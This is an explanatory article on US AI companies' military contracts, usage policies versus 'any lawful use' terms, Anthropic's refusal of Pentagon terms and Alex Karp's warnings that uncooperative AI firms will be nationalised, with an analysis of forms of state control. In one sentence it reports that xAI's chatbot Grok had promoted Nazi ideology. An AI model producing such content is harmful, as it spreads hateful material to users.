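# Cooperate or Be Nationalised: AI Companies, Military Work and the Threat of State Takeover

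## How AI companies became suppliers to the military

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. As late as 2023, OpenAI forbade all military use of its models, and Google still had a public pledge not to build AI for weapons. By mid-2025, all four companies held contracts with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War).

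The contracts raised the question of whether an AI company may limit what the armed forces do with its model. Some executives, officials and writers think that a company that insists on such limits will eventually face nationalisation, in which the state takes the company, or control of it, from its private owners. Their argument drew wide attention in early 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

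### What the military buys

The main thing the military buys is a model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that answers written requests. Military staff mostly use it as office workers do, to summarise reports, write code or draft documents. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported signs that US personnel already used ChatGPT-based tools for paperwork. It also noted that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which directly aids combat operations, had talked openly about giving ChatGPT to its analysts.

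A model on its own has no access to the customer's files. An integrator, such as the data-analysis company Palantir, provides software that gathers the customer's reports, images and sensor data in one place, where the model can work on them. An analyst may use the model every day without dealing with the company that made it. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) described two such routes. Headquarters and combatant commands reached the models through a workspace that runs on software from the firm Ask Sage. Other staff reached them through platforms they already used, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and choose targets.

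The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 systems hold sensitive but unclassified data, and level 6 systems hold data up to secret. Classified networks have no link to the public internet, so someone has to get official authorisation, install the model inside the network, and repeat the installation for each new version. The supplier can't watch what users do there as it watches its ordinary customers. Unless it places its own filters and security-cleared staff inside the system, as OpenAI later arranged to do, its main protection is the wording of the contract.

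### Usage policies and the "any lawful use" term

A usage policy is the part of that wording that lists what customers may not do. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that takes effect on 20 November 2026 prohibits using its services for fraud, election interference, or "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons". Customers who break the rules can lose access. OpenAI may grant chosen partners exceptions case by case, on written conditions, and it reviews national security uses before approving them.

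Such a policy forbids some things that are legal. For example, an engineer at an American arms manufacturer can legally ask a model to help improve the casing of an artillery shell that the army has ordered, but OpenAI's policy forbids this unless OpenAI has made an exception for her employer. Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, pointed to this difference between the policy and the law when she told The Intercept that developing weapons and waging war are "lawful to various extents".

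An "any lawful use" term, which some contracts word as "all lawful purposes", lets the government use the model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. The arms engineer could go ahead, and so could a military user with a far more contentious request, provided that the Pentagon's lawyers found it legal. The supplier can still decline to sell, but once it has sold under this term it can't refuse a particular use. If no law covers a new use of AI, the contract doesn't restrict it either.

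### Google and Project Maven, 2018

Google faced the problem of working for the military before companies were selling chatbots. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into military work. The Department, quoted by Global News, said the aim was to turn an "enormous volume of data" into "actionable intelligence and insights". Google signed a contract that September to help identify objects in drone video.

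Google's staff found out about the project, and in the spring of 2018 they wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Their letter began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The New York Times reported more than 3,100 signatures in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, and the Software Ethics Casebook puts the eventual number at nearly 4,000. The signatories feared that better analysis of drone footage would lead to better-aimed drone strikes. They also answered the objection that somebody else would do the work, writing that the participation of Microsoft and Amazon "doesn't make this any less risky for Google", given its motto and its reach into the lives of billions of users (Common Dreams, 2018). Academics backed them in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*.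 Some employees resigned. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of dozens, while Gizmodo counted about a dozen.

On 7 June 2018 Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technology whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The same day the head of Google Cloud, Diane Greene (2018), wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that the Maven contract was limited and that its "overarching intent" was to save lives. She said Google would honour the contract but would not seek follow-on work.

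Google only let one contract run out, though people often remember this as its break with the military. In the same document as the weapons pledge, the company promised to keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Kelleher thought the pledge was vague, and with reason, because it covered only technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury. It was unclear whether that included software that sorts drone footage.

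The Pentagon found other suppliers. Microsoft said in October 2018 that it would sell AI and other advanced technology to the Department of Defense, and Palantir later built the Maven Smart System. By 2025, military users were getting new models from the frontier companies through that system.

### The companies change their rules, 2024–2025

OpenAI moved first. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" by name. The company then removed the second phrase without announcing the change, which The Intercept noticed two days later. A spokesman, Niko Felix, said that OpenAI wanted rules that were easy to remember and apply, and that it still forbade using its tools to develop weapons or injure people. In a later email, he said the company wanted to be able to discuss "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as the cybersecurity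 tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Critics did not think OpenAI had rewritten its policy for readability. Khlaaf, who had earlier written a paper with OpenAI researchers that identified the dangers of military use, saw a shift in emphasis from safety to mere legality. She warned that models prone to bias and false statements would make military operations less precise and add to civilian casualties. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found the timing notable because AI systems were then in use for targeting in Gaza. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, made what now looks like the most perceptive prediction, that banning only "weapons" left OpenAI room to support military operations as long as it did not directly develop weapons in the narrow sense.

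In October 2024 OpenAI made a fuller case for national security work. It cited its work with DARPA and the national laboratories, and promised "a careful, measured approach" with clear guardrails. It also said, in a passage quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach*, that AI could help to "protect people, deter adversaries, and even prevent future conflict". That December, eleven months after the policy change, OpenAI partnered with Anduril, a maker of military drones and surveillance systems, to improve defences against hostile drones, which was roughly what Suchman had described. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the announcement by Anduril (2024) that the work would help protect US military personnel.

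Two other companies had acted in between. On 4 November 2024 Meta opened Llama, its family of downloadable models, to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Its licence had ruled out military use until then. Meta argued that America and its allies would be better off if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world's standard. Only days earlier, news had broken that researchers with ties to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes despite the licence, which showed how little a usage policy can do once anybody can download the model.

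Anthropic, known for its caution about AI, announced three days after Meta that Palantir and Amazon Web Services would offer its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies. Claude would run inside Palantir's platform, on Amazon's cloud, in a system approved for secret data. Anthropic kept its usage policy but wrote exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, though not to design weapons or carry out domestic surveillance. The following June it released Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. By September 2025 the remaining limits were causing trouble with the Trump administration because they hindered surveillance work at the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration service.

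On 4 February 2025, Google rewrote its AI principles and removed the list of applications it would not pursue. It replaced its pledges on weapons and surveillance with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). Google kept its commitment to international law and human rights, and said it would continue to weigh benefits against risks for each project.

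Google's *Responsible AI*, a post by the executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, gave three reasons: AI had become a general-purpose technology, governments and standards bodies now had frameworks of their own, and there was a global competition for AI leadership. They wrote that democracies should lead, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". Four months earlier, OpenAI had written "guided by values like freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". In *Talk Is Easy*, the Indian journalist Madhavankutty Pillai (2025) wrote that the reason was "obviously commercial".

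Both explanations could be true, and nobody outside the companies can say how much each one mattered. But neither Google in this post nor OpenAI in its replies to The Intercept cited fear of the state as a reason. OpenAI loosened its rules about two years before the Pentagon moved to remove such limits from its AI contracts, and Google did so eleven months before. That makes it hard to treat these particular changes as evidence that companies cooperate because they expect a takeover.

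### The contracts, GenAI.mil and the January 2026 memorandum

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Department committed far less than the combined $800 million that day. The money was for "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps by itself. Doug Matty, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, argued that commercial products would speed up the adoption of AI in warfighting, intelligence and office work. The choice of xAI, Elon Musk's company, surprised some observers. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) pointed out that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had just been in the news for promoting Nazi ideology.

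GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main chatbot service, followed in December 2025. It offers commercial AI models to the Department's three million military and civilian staff. The first was Google's Gemini, seven years after the Maven protest. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that staff could use the platform for research, formatting documents and analysing video or imagery. He added that the Department was "pushing all of our chips in on artificial intelligence", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

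Hegseth signed the Department's new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. It was one of three memoranda of that date. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explained to defence contractors that together they set a wartime pace for AI, data and innovation. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) listed seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including GenAI.mil, drone swarms and AI agents that support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". In the Department's accompanying release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, officials gave Gemini and Grok as examples of the models on offer but did not mention Claude.

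The strategy put new demands on suppliers. Hegseth wanted the latest models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, had said that most commercial offerings "aren't yet technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles". Since then, the models had improved a great deal and the Pentagon had become more willing to take risks. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, written by Elise Annett and Giordano for the National Defense University, described the plans as a "reconfiguration of decision-making authority" as well as a purchase of software.

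Under a heading that favoured "Hard-Nosed Realism" over "Utopian Idealism", Hegseth wrote that the Department must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until early July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Department buys AI services.

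The protection left by the word "lawful" depends partly on the Department's own rules, some of which, such as its directive on autonomous weapons, are internal policy and not acts of Congress. In the same memorandum, Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive requirements that do not come from statute. He did not specify whether this power covered the weapons directive, but a supplier who signed the new term would have no say in that decision. Google, OpenAI and xAI later accepted some form of these terms, and Anthropic refused.

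## The argument: cooperate or be nationalised

Anthropic made its refusal public at the end of February 2026. Within days Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, gave the best-known warning that AI companies will be nationalised if they refuse to work with the military. He had a close view of the dispute because the Pentagon mainly used Anthropic's Claude models through Palantir's software.

### Karp's warning in March 2026

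Karp was speaking in Washington at the American Dynamism Summit, a yearly conference run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The United States and Israel had started bombing Iran that weekend. According to the transcript of The a16z Show's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026), he said that Silicon Valley could not take away "everyone's white collar job" and also "screw the military". Using a slur against disabled people, he said that anyone who did not expect this to lead to "nationalization of our technology" was stupid.

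Karp argued that AI companies could give each party its own reason to turn on them. He imagined an executive who has to explain to Republicans in Congress why he makes $100 million while a soldier from Iowa can't tell his wife that he has the best technology. The executive then has to tell progressive Democrats that their voters are about to lose their jobs. Karp called the result a "horseshoe effect", in which left and right agree only that the state should take over AI. He expected politicians to act when they noticed that this was "the one winning issue", and he saw proposals for a wealth tax as an early sign.

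In that account, refusing military work is only one more grievance. Karp gave it a bigger role on CNBC the same month, in remarks quoted in Rude Vulture's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Predicts AI Will Shift Political Power*. He argued that AI puts the public at risk, and that the only possible justification is that America's adversaries would otherwise build it first and impose their own rules. If companies "decouple this from the support of the military", they will have "an enormous problem explaining to the American people" why the public should carry that risk. By this reasoning, a company that keeps its AI from the armed forces gives up its best justification for the harm that AI does at home.

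This part of Karp's case is the most interesting because it explains why lost jobs and refused contracts might do more harm together than separately. But "only" is too strong, because voters might accept some disruption in return for other benefits, whatever a company's relations with the Pentagon. Karp himself said at the summit that the technology could help people live longer, healthier lives and raise the incomes of vocational workers.

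He modelled his remedy on Hollywood, which he said began rating its own films because it expected that Washington would otherwise do so and "butcher it". He thought AI companies should likewise agree among themselves on what to do about white-collar workers and the battlefield. For the battlefield he proposed a "rebuttable presumption" that companies will do the most they can to bring soldiers home safely. In law, a rebuttable presumption is a default that holds until someone gives a good enough reason against it. A company could still object to a particular use, but it would have to justify its objection.

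Gizmodo summed up the talk as advice to do what the Trump administration asks or be prepared for nationalisation. Karp was asking for somewhat less. A week or so later he told Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, that he was "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI, and that a consortium of companies should set them. He wanted "wide license" for the Department of Defense alone, arguing that China, Russia and Iran would build the same weapons whatever America did. He said he would favour very heavy legal constraints if he knew that they wouldn't.

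The comparison with Hollywood suits his advice about domestic agencies much better than his advice about the military. The studios kept the power to write their own rules, which a company gives up when it signs an "any lawful use" term.

### The prediction of June 2026

By June, Karp was more certain that nationalisation was coming and gave a different reason for it. On TBPN, a technology talk show that OpenAI had recently bought, he said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, also reported that Karp had been ringing the heads of large companies. "I've been telling them for six months we're going to be nationalized," he said.

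Karp blamed executives who boast that AI let them fire most of their staff. He said they "might as well" sign up to the manifesto of Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, especially if they had really cut jobs because a competitor was beating them. Fore (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says executives who brag about their AI cuts*, pointed out that Karp himself had said in August 2025 that Palantir aimed to multiply its revenue by ten while going from 4,100 employees to 3,600. He planned to cut staff mostly by freezing hiring, but by the end of the year headcount had risen to 4,429. Still, his complaint was about what executives say, and if people turn against AI because they can't find work, more tactful announcements won't help much.

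On 10 June Karp told CNBC that "nationalization is coming". Sanders had just proposed that the public should own half of the largest AI companies. Karp said that if the country kept going as it was, in two years people would no longer think Sanders progressive and would ask him, "you only want 50%?" In the full transcript, *Alex Karp* (2026), he attributed this mainly to AI creating "massive resources" that would go disproportionately to people who were already rich. When the interviewer, Sara Eisen, asked whether he expected mass job losses, he said the bigger problem was the number of people who would have to retrain.

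The press disagreed about what Karp had predicted. The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026) reported that he expected full nationalisation within two years. Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Says Bernie Sanders Will Regret Only Wanting 50% Public Ownership* took him to mean that full nationalisation would become the mainstream position of the left. The transcript supports Gizmodo's reading. Karp did say that nationalisation was coming, but his two-year forecast was for a change in opinion. These are very different predictions, because a demand can be popular for decades without becoming law.

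In the June interview, Karp no longer said that refusing to serve the military would bring on a takeover, though in March that refusal had been half of the cause. He talked at length about the armed forces, but as customers. He may just have been answering different questions, since Eisen had asked how Palantir could stay out of party politics. The debate had also changed, because Sanders, who was now making the loudest demand for public ownership, based it on jobs and wealth.

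If anger about jobs and wealth is enough to cause a takeover, signing a defence contract gives an AI company little protection. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and Anthropic didn't, yet Sanders's proposal covers all three.

If Karp remembered correctly, he was already predicting nationalisation six months before 10 June, in early December 2025. That was a month before Hegseth's memorandum, and before Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon had properly begun or any company had publicly refused the new terms.

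### The argument in five premises

Karp never set out his reasoning step by step, and others who make similar warnings rarely do. A reasonable reconstruction looks like this:

1. States will not let a private company decide how they use a militarily decisive technology.
2. Companies that refuse the military while destroying jobs will turn politicians and the public towards takeover.
3. The state is able to take over.
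4. Cooperation prevents takeover.
5. Takeover is worse than cooperation.

Therefore, companies should cooperate on the state's terms.

"Takeover" here means nationalisation, or a seizure that puts the state in charge of a company's operations. Losing a contract doesn't count, even if the loss is very expensive.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are forecasts about what governments, voters and politicians will do, so events can prove them wrong. The claim that states won't let a company decide is easy to confuse with the claim that they *shouldn't*, which is a view about who ought to control weapons in a democracy. Many people hold both views, but someone could think elected governments ought to have the last word and still expect them to put up with an uncooperative supplier, as the Pentagon did in 2018 when Google chose not to renew its Maven contract.

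Whether premise 3 is true depends mostly on present law and government capacity. Lawyers can read the statutes now, though they have to guess how courts would rule, and engineers can consider whether a government could run an AI company whose researchers had resigned. Karp treated the answer as obvious and concentrated on the politics.

Premise 5 is a value judgement, and the "should" in the conclusion depends on it. Karp's audience of founders and investors hardly needed persuading that losing their companies would be bad. Sanders would not accept the premise, at least as a statement about the public good. An executive who thinks the military's terms would lead to serious wrongdoing might not accept it either, because she might prefer an open takeover, which Congress and the courts would have to argue over, to a contract that makes her company a willing participant.

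Even someone who accepts that takeover would be terrible needs to know how much cooperation lowers the risk. Call the chance of takeover *p* if the company refuses and *q* if it cooperates. Let *T* stand for how bad a takeover would be, and *C* for how bad it would be to accept the state's terms. On average, refusing costs *p* × *T*, and cooperating costs *C* + *q* × *T*. Fear of takeover is therefore a good enough reason to cooperate only if

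(*p* − *q*) × *T* > *C*.

If, to use invented numbers, refusing carries a 10% chance of takeover and cooperating an 8% chance, takeover has to be more than 50 times as bad as accepting the terms for the argument to work. If cooperating cuts the chance to 1%, takeover only has to be about 11 times as bad. Karp's warnings, and most of the discussion that followed them, were about *p*, the chance of takeover for an industry that refuses. But the decision depends on the gap between *p* and *q*, the chance if it cooperates. Anger about jobs and wealth, which the June version of his argument cites, raises both, so it could make takeover more likely without giving a company more reason to sign.

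The calculation leaves out other consequences of refusing, such as lost sales, angry customers or an official blacklisting. These may be excellent reasons to cooperate, but they are ordinary business reasons that would apply even without a threat of nationalisation.

Karp's forecast concerned "our industry" as a whole, and voters who are angry with AI companies may not distinguish between them. One company's refusal to cooperate could then expose all the others to nationalisation, and no company could protect itself by cooperating alone. That would explain why Karp was phoning his peers and calling for a consortium. But the argument is then weaker as advice to any single company, which can't control what its rivals do.

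### Prediction, threat and excuse

People in three different positions can say, in almost the same words, "If AI companies don't work with the military, the government will take them over."

When an observer makes this argument, it is a prediction, and the evidence for or against it will come from law, history and opinion polls. Karp's remarks are predictions because he holds no public office and can't nationalise a company.

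If the speaker is an official with some power to carry it out, the same sentence is a threat. It is then partly evidence of what the official intends, and saying it can make it more likely to come true. Unlike with a prediction, the company also has to ask whether the official has the legal authority, whether he is bluffing, and whether giving in will bring more demands. It also needs to check what is being threatened. Officials threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and then did so. That shuts a company out of defence work, which is close to the opposite of taking it over.

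A company that wants a military contract can use the threat of nationalisation as an excuse, telling its staff, its customers or itself that it has no real choice. The prediction may still be correct, but it is an excuse if the company would have signed anyway.

It is hard to tell from outside whether fear of nationalisation led OpenAI to make its deal with the Pentagon. According to Futurism, Casey Newton suggested on Hard Fork, the podcast he co-hosts, that OpenAI might be seeking an agreement partly to relieve the pressure on the whole industry. On that reading, fear of nationalisation was a real reason for the deal. But Sam Altman had just said that nationalisation did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory". If he meant it, that fear can't have weighed very much with him.

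Futurism also reported that Elon Musk replied "Good point" on social media to Karp's March remarks. Musk's xAI already had a Pentagon contract and stood to gain if a rival gave up its objections or lost the customer. The reply is too short to judge his motive by, but it shows how easily a supplier can adopt an observer's prediction that makes its own decision look good.

Karp's case is also ambiguous. He told the summit that he was "in the middle of" the dispute and wanted to stay there. Because he did business with both sides, an executive who got a call from him might well have wondered whether his prediction was also a message from the Pentagon. Karp didn't claim to be speaking for the Pentagon, but listeners have to judge for themselves how much weight to give that.

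### The older claim that technology companies owe a debt

For years Karp had also been justifying military work as a duty, a reason that has nothing to do with fear. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, argued that the software industry should rebuild its relationship with government. They complained that Silicon Valley had spent its talent on advertising, shopping and video-sharing, and wrote that its "engineering elite" has "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation".

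In April 2026 Palantir posted *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary of the book, on X. It begins by claiming that Silicon Valley "owes a moral debt to the country that made its rise possible". It also says that adversaries will build AI weapons whatever Americans decide, and that companies should meet a Marine's request for software as readily as a request for an improved rifle. It says the country can keep debating whether a war is right but should not waver in equipping the people it sends to fight. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, wrote that the argument was aimed at employees who resist military work, like those at Google in 2018.

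None of the 22 points mentions nationalisation. People often confuse the two arguments because both end with companies working for the military, but one can fail without the other. If Congress banned the nationalisation of AI companies, Karp's warning would no longer apply, but the argument that the companies owe the country a debt would be unaffected. A company that feels it owes the country nothing might still sign a military contract for fear of being nationalised.

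The objections differ too. Someone who doubts the moral debt might say that companies already repay it through taxes, or that owing the country something doesn't entitle a particular defence secretary to set the terms. Anthropic's behaviour doesn't look like a simple refusal to serve. It was already a military supplier, and it objected to two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. An engineer could fully accept the moral debt and still object to those uses.

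In the book's preface, Karp and Zamiska regret that the state has withdrawn from large projects like those that produced the atomic bomb and the internet, and has left the next breakthroughs to private companies. One obvious answer would be for the state to build advanced AI itself. Altman has said this might be better, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has predicted it. Karp and Zamiska want a partnership instead.

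### Palantir's commercial interest

Palantir makes money when the military uses AI through its software, and the models inside that software largely come from other companies. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, explained in March that if the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Palantir would lose one of its best models and have to rebuild parts of its platform mid-contract. Karp therefore had an immediate reason to want Anthropic to settle.

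Karp also has a longer-term interest, because Palantir would be better off if the model makers were obedient, cheap and easy to swap. The frontier AI companies have begun selling directly to the large organisations that Palantir serves, and investors worry that they will replace Palantir. Karp told CNBC in June that the value lies in "implementation", which is what Palantir sells. By July he was accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of imposing a "wealth tax on American business" through their prices. SiliconANGLE's *When the sovereign AI diagnosis goes prime time* (2026) noted that Palantir and the chipmaker Nvidia had just released a joint product for customers who want more control over their AI.

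It is less clear what Palantir would gain from actual nationalisation. State-owned models might still need Palantir's software to reach soldiers, or the government might decide to own that software too. The Next Web observed that Karp did not discuss how a takeover would affect his own company. At the summit he talked about nationalising "our" technology, which suggests he thought Palantir could be taken over too.

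Critics have emphasised Palantir's financial interests. A blog post that borrows Palantir's title, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, argued that rearming Germany and Japan, another of the 22 points, would raise tensions from which the company would profit. Those interests are a good reason to read Karp carefully, but they can't show that he is wrong about whether voters want to nationalise AI companies or whether the law allows it. His business may also have taught him more about the risk than most people know.

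Karp's interest does matter where he asks people to take his word. His forecast rests partly on conversations with politicians "in private rooms", which nobody else can check. He also assured Mathews that there was "never a sense" that the Pentagon would use these AI products inside the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the Pentagon refused to accept a safeguard against that use. Karp and Amodei each had a business at stake, and neither published the negotiations. Outsiders should give Karp's assurance little weight until documents or sworn testimony support it.

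## Degrees of state control, from contract to ownership

People who warn about nationalisation, or call for it, use the word to mean very different things. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) used it for government stakes in private companies. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used it for a set of vetoes over decisions at U.S. Steel. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* used it for turning both companies into national laboratories under democratic control. A founder who hears Karp's warning needs to know which of these to expect, because the government becoming a minor shareholder is a far smaller threat than losing the company.

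### What counts as nationalisation

A state nationalises a company when it takes either the company itself or the power to run it from the private owners. Running a company means choosing its leaders and telling them what to make, whom to hire and whom to sell to. The power to block particular decisions falls short of nationalisation, because the managers can still choose any option the state hasn't forbidden.

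A government that buys every share of a company has nationalised it even if it pays a fair price, while ruining a company without compensating its owners is not nationalisation. The size of a government's shareholding matters only because of the votes that come with it. More than half is normally enough for control, since a majority of votes elects the board. Sanders's proposal for half of the largest AI companies is almost exactly at that threshold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* (2026), the government's shares would carry voting rights and board seats. With the other half spread among many investors, that would probably amount to control in practice.

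A temporary seizure counts as a takeover too, even though the owners keep their legal title.

### Nine forms of control

The table lists nine forms of state control, ordered roughly by how much the state gains. The US government has so far used only the first four on a frontier AI company.

| Form | What the state gains | Who owns the firm | Who decides what it builds | Who decides how customers use it | Do the owners get paid? |
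|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying on agreed terms | Use of the product, within limits | Private owners | The company | The company and the state, by contract | Yes, the contract price |
| Demanding terms, such as "any lawful use" | Use without the supplier's limits | Private owners | The company | The state, for its own uses | Yes, the contract price |
| Excluding a supplier | Freedom from a supplier it distrusts | Private owners | The company | The company, for its remaining customers | No, and they lose sales |
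| Restricting release or export | A veto over who gets the product | Private owners | The company | The state decides who may have it, and the company sets other terms | Usually not |
| Compelling production | Goods or services on demand | Private owners | The state, for its own orders | The state, for its own orders | Yes, for the orders |
| Equity stake or golden share | Part of the profits, or a veto over chosen decisions | Mostly or wholly private owners | The company, subject to any veto | The company, subject to any veto | Depends on the deal |
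| Temporary seizure | Command of the company for a period | Private owners keep the title | The state | The state | In principle, for the period |
| Permanent ownership | Lasting command, and the profits | The state | The state | The state | In principle, though the price may end up in court |
| Single state project | Command of the whole frontier | The state owns the project, and companies may survive beside it | The state | The state | Depends on what it takes from them |

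Exclusion fits this order badly because it gives the government less use of the AI than an ordinary contract would. A government can also skip forms. For example, it could compel production under the Defense Production Act without ever having bought anything from the company.

A government can also take temporary ownership of a company without seizing it. During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government took stakes in General Motors and the insurer AIG, which were close to bankruptcy. It sold the stakes when the emergency was over, according to Marketplace's *Why Intel warns that government stake may hurt shareholders* (2025).

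The single state project comes last because it covers a whole field of technology, while the other forms cover one company at a time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. They think this would carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, partly because it could provoke war. They are just as worried about private companies carrying on with little interference.

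### Soft nationalisation

Most of the forms in the table leave the company in private hands. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), the research group Convergence Analysis proposed that term for governments relying on these forms. It defined soft nationalisation as a gradual build-up of "policy levers" that give the state more say over what a company does, and total nationalisation as the state taking full ownership and control. The group listed thirteen sets of levers. Mild ones include safety reports and government liaison staff inside the company. Stronger ones include licences for large training runs, security clearances for researchers, government approval of customers and seats on the board.

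The group also sketched how governments might combine these levers. In one scenario, set in 2029, US intelligence finds that China is building swarms of autonomous drones. Washington responds by requiring AI companies to devote substantial resources to military work, putting its own representatives on their boards and issuing permits for advanced chips, but it doesn't buy any of the companies. The government buys a company outright in only one of the three scenarios. That company is a biotech startup whose software makes it easy to design bioweapons, and its shareholders get the full current valuation.

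Convergence Analysis gave two main reasons to expect soft forms of state control. First, taking over AI companies would be slow, expensive and unpopular, because frontier AI had more than $1 trillion of private funding and companies such as Google had integrated their AI laboratories into the rest of their business. Second, it argued that the state wants only certain kinds of control, mostly over cyber operations, weapons and what reaches China, and that owning the companies would add little.

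The second reason has held up better than the first. A commenter called Akash replied that if the government became very worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, officials would find a way around the economic and legal obstacles. That seems right, so the size of the industry is a poor guide to what would happen in an emergency.

The term "soft nationalisation" is useful mainly when the controls single out a few companies and officials can decide case by case. If every rule on what a company may sell counts, then most of the economy qualifies. American drug companies, for example, can't sell a new medicine without federal approval, but nobody calls Pfizer softly nationalised.

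Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a way the government could hurt AI companies far more than most soft controls would, without taking ownership of any of them. Training a frontier model needs enormous computing power. The government could use the Defense Production Act to make suppliers accept its contracts and to control the distribution of scarce materials and services. If it claimed most of the advanced computing power for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model. She notes that this would not be literal nationalisation but "could produce a similar result in practice", and that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

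If a government bought up all the chips, an AI company would still have its shareholders, managers and offices, so it would not have been nationalised under the definition above. But its owners might be worse off than if it had, because the government would be paying the chip suppliers instead of paying the owners for their company.

### Two hard cases: Intel and U.S. Steel

The Intel deal shows how little control can come with a large shareholding. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 9.9% of the struggling chipmaker in return for $8.9 billion in grants that the Biden administration had already awarded, making the government Intel's largest shareholder. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* called this a marked shift, because the United States had generally avoided owning parts of private firms for decades.

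The terms gave the government little control over Intel. It got no board seat and no right to inside information, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security* (2026). Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* gives the fullest account of the terms. The government generally has to vote as Intel's board recommends, with exceptions for matters such as those that could endanger the funding agreement or Intel's relationship with Washington. Intel issued about 275 million shares at closing, for $5.7 billion, and set aside about 159 million more to release as it earned payments for making chips for the government. The Commerce Department also has a five-year right to buy up to 241 million more shares at $20 each, but only if a condition about Intel's ownership of its chip-making business is met.

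Whether Intel's other shareholders got anything in return for the dilution of their holdings is disputed. Intel received money sooner and without having to finish factories first. But the Los Angeles Times commentary *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) described the government's shares as free, because the government had already promised the money. By August 2026 the shares were worth nearly $44 billion.

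The way the government got the shares is more worrying. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. A shareholder suing over the deal cites Intel's own notes of a call with a Commerce Department lawyer. According to Kasanmascheff's report of those notes, the lawyer warned that the board could face unpredictable consequences if it refused. The government was therefore able to put pressure on Intel before it owned any of the company. Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute told Marketplace that Intel would now make decisions partly to keep the White House happy. That is plausible, but a chipmaker waiting for federal grants already had good reason to do so.

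State ownership can also give companies influence over the government. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* describes the government's stake in Intel as a form of corporate capture that weakens the state's ability to direct the economy. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) cites Norway, whose state fund owns large stakes in oil companies. This ownership doesn't seem to have made the companies greener, and it has made the government slower to act on climate change.

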